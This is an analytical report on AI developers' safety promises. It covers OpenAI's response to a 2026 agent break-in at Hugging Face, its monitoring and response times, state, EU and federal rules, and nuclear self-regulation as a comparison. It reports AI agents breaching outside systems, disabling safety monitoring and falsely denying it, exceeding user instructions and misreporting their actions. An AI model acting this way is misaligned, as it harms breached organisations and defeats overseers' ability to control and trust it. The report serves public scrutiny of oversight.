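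The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. So OpenAI could have followed its framework exactly and still caused the break-in.

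### The slowdown in August

OpenAI quickly stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, which it said had played no part in the break-in. The company slowed Astra's development, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required this.

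OpenAI's delay of Astra followed its if-then commitment roughly as written. The company acted without waiting to settle whether the model had reached the threshold, as Anthropic had in May 2025. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. OpenAI described the cost and delays to its research as "great" but gave no total.

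The one figure OpenAI did publish is for its new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run models for the monitored work. A job that needs 1,000 hours of chip time would therefore need about 200 more. The monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The match with the 20% pledged in 2023 is a coincidence, since monitoring current models is not research on controlling future ones. But the new figure is more useful, because it shows how much computing power a particular safeguard needs.

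The monitoring still leaves time for harm. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work, so an hour could pass. In November the company described tighter controls. It now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, not counting the time it takes someone to notice the problem and give the instruction.

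OpenAI did slow down, but only briefly. In *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model did meet the "Critical" threshold, the first it had placed at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rolling the model out as GPT-6 Astra by early September, about a month after the first warning. OpenAI itself judged that the added safeguards were good enough.

### The shelved release

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in the company's coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, 2026). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without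 checking with them. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) added that it sometimes did not accurately report what it had done.

This is strong evidence of follow-through. OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market and publicly admitted an embarrassing reason. The decision also matches the company's statement six weeks earlier that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, a requirement GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not meet.

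This decision supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. The problem was the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold, and OpenAI had not told the public in advance what score would stop a release. It is therefore hard to tell whether the company applied a firm standard or made a sensible decision in one case. The public learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day.

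OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, and another incident so soon after the break-in would have been very damaging. Still, OpenAI did not release a flawed product under pressure, as companies often do.

The disruption may have been modest, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and customers waited a month or two for a newer model instead of losing one altogether. That is a reasonable outcome if the developers fixed the faults, but less reassuring if the later model passed because OpenAI had changed the tests. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This fits the events of August and September, but it is again the company's own assessment.

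On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI proposed a practice that would make such decisions easier to judge. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. If OpenAI published even a shortened safety case for each release, outsiders could at least compare the argument with what happened later.

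### Other incidents and the lawsuit

The break-in was one of several failures. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent in their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

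OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, since outsiders would probably never have discovered most of them. A company that investigates thoroughly and reports everything will look worse than one that does neither, so the number of incidents is a poor basis for ranking companies.

The delays in disclosure are harder to excuse, whatever incident-reporting law required, because a government cannot check its systems or warn its citizens about a breach it does not know of. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

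California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), reported the state's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which implies it was the first sign of serious danger, but other incidents had already occurred in May and June. If OpenAI knew about them before the July test, the state has a stronger argument that the attack was foreseeable. If OpenAI discovered them only in a later review, the attack was harder to foresee, but the company's monitoring had missed a lot.

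No court has ruled on these allegations yet, but the case gives OpenAI a reason to care about safeguards, which its pledge of computing power never did. When the Superalignment team ended, the company got bad publicity and lost some researchers, but no public authority could make it provide the computing power it had promised and not delivered.

### The dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

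Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, especially details of security weaknesses, and staff can break a legitimate rule while trying to improve safety. But even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator. METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in only two months earlier, so this uncertainty affected one of the few ways outsiders learned what happened inside OpenAI.

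The firings alone do not show that OpenAI punished dissent. The evidence would be stronger if safety staff began to leave in large numbers, or if evaluators found that employees had stopped telling them about problems.

### What outsiders cannot see

Several of the most important questions about these promises have answers that probably exist in OpenAI's files:

| Open question | What would help to answer it |
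|---|---|
| Did alignment research ever receive the promised computing power? | Records of how OpenAI has allocated computing power since July 2023 |
| Has the safety committee ever delayed a release, or asked to? | Its minutes and the reports it received |
| Did GPT-6.2 Astra pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed? | The release standard and both sets of results |
| What did OpenAI know before the July break-in? | An incident log showing when staff discovered each case |
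| Why did OpenAI dismiss the three researchers? | The investigation's findings and the communications in dispute |

California's lawsuit may make some of the incident records public. OpenAI has also begun to give more outsiders access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on the day California sued, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings.

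Good access of this kind could show whether OpenAI applies the same standard to each new model and whether its monitoring catches what it should. The pilot is unlikely to show whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge or whether its safety committee would ever overrule management, because its stated scope does not cover the company's computing budget or the committee's deliberations.

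## Turning AI company promises into enforceable duties

OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team had no legal force, so nobody could fine the company for giving the team too little. Governments have tried to give safety promises more weight in three ways. The European Union offers a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they are obeying a binding law. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The Trump administration's accord with six companies is not legally binding but has had deadlines since December 2026.

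| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the regulator | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same as SB 53 | Set up internal controls, a safety team, an outside audit and a board committee |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general and a new state office | An auditor hired by each company, and its own board |
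| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (under the law behind the code) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Signed in September 2026, first deadlines on 31 December |
| Can a company refuse? | It can refuse the code but not the law | No | No | Yes |
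| Enforcement so far | Requests for information | No publicly known fine | Not yet in force | None |

### The European code

The code matters because the EU's AI Act is behind it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document certain information about the model and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

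Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must send the office a report on each new model before releasing it in Europe, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies don't have to publish all of these documents, so the regulator may know much more than the scorers who rely on published material.

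Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but it has advantages. The European Commission has said that it will judge signatories mainly by whether they follow the code. Companies that refuse to sign must show in some other way that they are obeying the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the first signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

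The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul. If its models are advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, it must now give a regulator a framework, though it may not have to publish it.

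Meta refused to sign the code, though it still has to obey the AI Act. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and argued that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported.

The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act, but not the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

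The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it had questioned OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Outside reviewers of the earlier voluntary commitments could not demand more evidence in this way.

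In early December, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) relayed reports that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. But Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, but these models got out during tests. If that objection succeeds, the regulator with the strongest powers may be unable to act on some of the most serious failures so far.

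### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

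The law also requires a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. This partly closes the gap left by the word "deployment" in the Seoul commitments. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they are following their frameworks. A company that breaks its promises and knowingly claims otherwise could therefore be fined for the claim as well as for the lapse.

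Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone.

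New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own frameworks allowed, and would have set fines of up to $30 million. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

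The public record of enforcement is short. In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked companies against the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as "High", and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own goals. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied with the law.

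A legal advocacy group and a law firm have also filed a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face under California's computer fraud law, separate from the state's own suit against OpenAI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they also cited SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as an excuse.

### Promises a company can rewrite

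The main weakness of SB 53 is that companies write the promises they must keep, and can change them. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model before release. The company breaks the law if it releases a model without that test. But it probably stays within the law if it deletes the promise the day before releasing the untested model and publishes its reasons two weeks later, even though users face the same danger.

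SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment almost two months after the law took effect. Anthropic published its reasons, as the law would require for a change to a legally binding framework, but the pause commitment was probably not in such a framework. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements. A company with two documents can keep its ambitious promises in the voluntary one and limit the enforceable one to what it is sure to do.

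The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. If a framework promises to "consider" outside testing, almost anything the company does will comply. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that even fairly detailed wording leaves a lot of room for argument, and OpenAI can clarify that wording itself.

SB 53 is still better than a purely voluntary framework. A company cannot quietly drop a safeguard or excuse a past breach by rewriting its commitments afterwards. Those commitments must also cover certain subjects, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and the use of outside assessors, though the law does not require them to be ambitious. A legislature could strengthen this approach without writing the technical rules itself. For example, it could impose a 90-day delay on any change that weakens a safeguard, so that companies could not rewrite a promise just before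 a release.

In the EU, companies that sign the code also write their own frameworks, but the AI Act separately requires them to assess and reduce severe risks. A company that weakened its framework would still have this duty, and the AI Office could conclude that the new version was inadequate. The European approach is therefore stronger on paper, but its effect depends on whether the office has the expertise and political support to challenge a company's judgement. The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

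### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 came after a summer of security incidents and the industry's calls for a slowdown. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, which some later reports name instead.) Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have:

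1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and in use. These must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the authority to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
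4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The accord addresses real weaknesses, including the lack of internal audit in most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A board committee that heard directly from a safety team might have learned of those concerns, but it would still have had to act on them.

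However, the companies had already promised or begun some of the work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic, for example, already had outside reviewers for its risk reports.

Much of the accord's text came from the industry. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, got the idea from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson and circulated a draft before the companies met Trump. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. This fits Lenox's account of industries that regulate themselves to discourage legislation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. The accord states, however, that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

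Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed both the European code and the accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting. Meta refused the code and drafted the accord. Meta's choices fit a preference for the promise with the weakest penalties, but the other companies' choices do not.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the companies would have to behave because their businesses were at stake. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's four steps do not provide for companies to police one another. American nuclear operators send experts into one another's plants, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board.

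Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that putting "so much faith in self-policing" was unwise because the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Zuckerberg responded to criticism that the accord did too little by saying it was only a start.

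### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the six companies on 3 December to set some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
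| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's dates make it easier to check than most of the 2023 White House promises. By New Year's Day, outsiders should be able to see whether each company has named an auditor and announced a roadmap. The commitment to a board review is looser, because the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim" to hold it by the end of January.

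The published commitments set no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor in December and have no results a year later. They also do not require companies to publish the findings. If an auditor privately reports a serious fault and the board decides not to fix it, the public may never find out.

The order of the deadlines is another problem, because the companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Hiring them first could help if they advise on the standards. But if each company sets its own standards, an auditor can report that the controls meet the standards without judging whether the standards are good enough. Under SB 53, too, a company can comply without having adequate standards.

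The accord also has no penalty for missing a deadline. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed. One of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might therefore face legal trouble, but one that openly admitted missing the deadline probably would not.

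### What a breach would cost

The AI Act and SB 53 set very different maximum fines. Under the AI Act, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline* explains. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under SB 53, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined at most $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of its turnover.

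Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves this company 50 million dollars or euros, and the authorities catch one breach in four. The fine must exceed 200 million for the company to expect to lose money by skipping it. The EU could impose three times that amount. California would have to prove more than 200 separate violations to exceed that threshold, and New York's fines are too small to make skipping the safeguard unprofitable.

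These are maximum penalties, and the AI Office has not yet fined anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Companies also have other reasons to comply. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost far more than a fine. A proven violation of SB 53 would bring bad publicity and might help private plaintiffs. Still, a very large company could treat California's fine as a minor expense, and the accord imposes no fine.

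### Support for regulation and opposition to bills

AI companies often call for regulation in general while opposing particular bills. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should license the most capable AI models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken the AI Act, partly by arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk.

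The sharpest dispute came in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, be able to shut their models down, and undergo external audits. It would also have allowed the state to sue if a model caused or imminently threatened serious harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California, and interfere with national security matters that should be left to the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta was particularly concerned about making developers liable for what others did with openly released models.

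Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted some of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it even though it would have covered his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

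SB 53 replaced most of these duties with transparency requirements, and the companies' positions on it were closer. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, saying it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. To avoid duplicate and conflicting requirements, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have reduced paperwork, but it could have left California with little power over companies that had signed either one. Both companies welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed the weakened version.

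The AI industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws, which it says would slow innovation and help China. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally and later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards.

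A company may oppose a bill because it is badly written, so opposition alone does not prove insincerity. Companies can also reasonably prefer a single federal law, since fifty sets of state rules would be expensive to follow and might not make anyone safer. But while Congress is deadlocked and the president opposes legislation, a company that will accept only federal rules is in practice choosing to have none. Supporting a specific bill with penalties is stronger evidence of sincerity than calling for regulation in general. Anthropic supported SB 53, though the law's fines are so small that the company risked little by doing so.

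Companies that prefer federal rules now have specific bills to support. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December, and none would override stronger state laws, so companies that mainly object to rules that differ from state to state may still oppose the bills.

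## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since 1980, under a federal regulator that can close them. They set up this system after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It is probably the most admired example of industry self-regulation. Plants became much more reliable afterwards, but the industry also changed in other ways. The system also depends on conditions that few other industries share.

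### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

Before 1979, utilities assured the public that backup systems made a serious accident extremely unlikely, and they tended to treat compliance with federal rules as proof of safety. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study based on more than a hundred interviews, describes safety practices at the time as appalling.

The accident began when a valve in the cooling system stuck open. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The building around the reactor held, so little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged the company to send out clearer instructions, but Three Mile Island never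 received them.

President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission concluded that the main problems were with people and organisations, not equipment, and warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It recommended strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

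When the report came out in autumn 1979, the industry was already planning an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set benchmarks, evaluate plants and accredit training. John Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, described the plans in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*. He told an audience that autumn that nuclear power was on trial, "probably for its life", but he still considered regulation "subordinate" to the industry's own efforts in its effect on real safety. INPO opened that December.

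### Inspections and ratings

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two on their report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and the plant's safety culture. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to focus only on meeting the listed items.

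Each site then received a grade from 1 (the best) to 5:

| Grade | Share of sites | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Congratulations in front of the whole industry |
| 2 | 40–50% | No special treatment |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% together | For a 4, the chief executive had to explain the problems to the other chief executives on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

INPO's president revealed the grades once a year at a private meeting with only the 26 chief executives. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes one of them telling Rees that seeing the ranking "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs". The executive called the method "management by embarrassment".

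The meeting gave chief executives a reason to follow what happened at their reactors. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

INPO is not very independent of the companies it inspects, since utility chief executives make up its board. According to Taylor and Wolak, its founders wanted directors from outside the industry but gave up the idea because utilities might not have accepted such a board as legitimate. INPO has some protection against weak inspections because its visiting inspectors cannot assess their own company and it pays its staff as well as the industry does, which government agencies often cannot do. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),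 had roughly ten times the staff and budget.

### Insurance and shared liability

Membership of INPO is voluntary, but a utility that left would have trouble insuring its plant, as Selby had expected in 1979. American nuclear utilities cover damage to their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. The insurer looks at INPO's grades at least once a year and charges lower premiums for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would arrange equivalent oversight. The oil spill commission reported that no utility had ever tried, and that the insurer's board would quickly discuss removing coverage if one did. This largely solves free-riding, because a company cannot stay out of the programme and keep running reactors on normal terms.

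Utilities are also liable for one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act limits what an operator must pay the public, but since a 1975 amendment, every reactor owner has had to contribute if the damage exceeds the operator's private insurance. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made utilities realise they were in effect insuring each other, and calls the arrangement a "suicide pact".

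Judging by the sums involved, this was probably not the main reason utilities founded INPO. In 1979 an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, so a company with ten reactors risked $50 million. In 1988, nine years after INPO was founded, Congress raised the limit to $63 million per reactor, or $630 million for the same company. Private insurance covered the public's claims from Three Mile Island, so owners of other reactors paid nothing.

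Utilities had more to lose from the political reaction. Another accident could have led the government to close every reactor in the country, including well-run ones. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", and Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this remark. Chemical companies share a reputation too, but the public could more easily imagine doing without nuclear power, since coal and gas plants also make electricity.

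### Peach Bottom

Some of INPO's members resisted it during its first five years. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, recalls in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that senior executives responded by reviewing INPO and giving it more authority. INPO first clearly demonstrated that authority at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric.

INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. According to Taylor and Wolak's summary of Rees's account, the inspectors found managers unwilling to enforce standards and a lack of support from the company's headquarters. A year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a stern letter to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive and met him privately, but the next inspection still found many faults.

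Records collected by the campaign group TMIA, including its *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, describe one INPO inspection that found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. TMIA reports that Pate warned the chief executive that this would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and having rubber band fights. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the sleeping as a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated.

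Even then Philadelphia Electric was slow to change. When INPO returned that October, it found little evidence that the company had held senior managers accountable. The company gave the NRC a plan for restarting the plant, but a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed. In 1988 the company's board forced several top executives to retire early. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant's safety and reliability improved.

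The oil spill commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown order and that the case established INPO's "clout" in the industry. But the order came 27 months after INPO's first report, and inspections, letters and private meetings in between had failed to change the company. INPO had no power to close the plant. The NRC did, and Philadelphia Electric also needed its approval to restart, which made the industry panel much harder to ignore. Peer pressure seems to have worked on this company only after the NRC's order had cut off its income from the plant.

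### What improved, and why

Wallace compares a typical American plant in the 1980s with one about 30 years after INPO's founding:

| Measure | 1980s | About 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | 91% |
| Radiation exposure | Within legal limits | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

The zero is the figure for a typical plant, so some plants still had emergency shutdowns. These shutdowns matter for safety because each one means something has gone wrong and puts extra demands on equipment and operators.

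No American plant has had a major accident since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. The industry had run for about 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before Three Mile Island, and ran for roughly 3,000 in the following three decades. If the true risk had stayed at one accident per 400 reactor-years, we would expect seven or eight more accidents in that time. But a single accident is too little data to estimate the true risk well. If the risk had always been one accident per 4,000 reactor-years, the industry would have had an almost even chance of avoiding another accident over those three decades without any improvement in safety.

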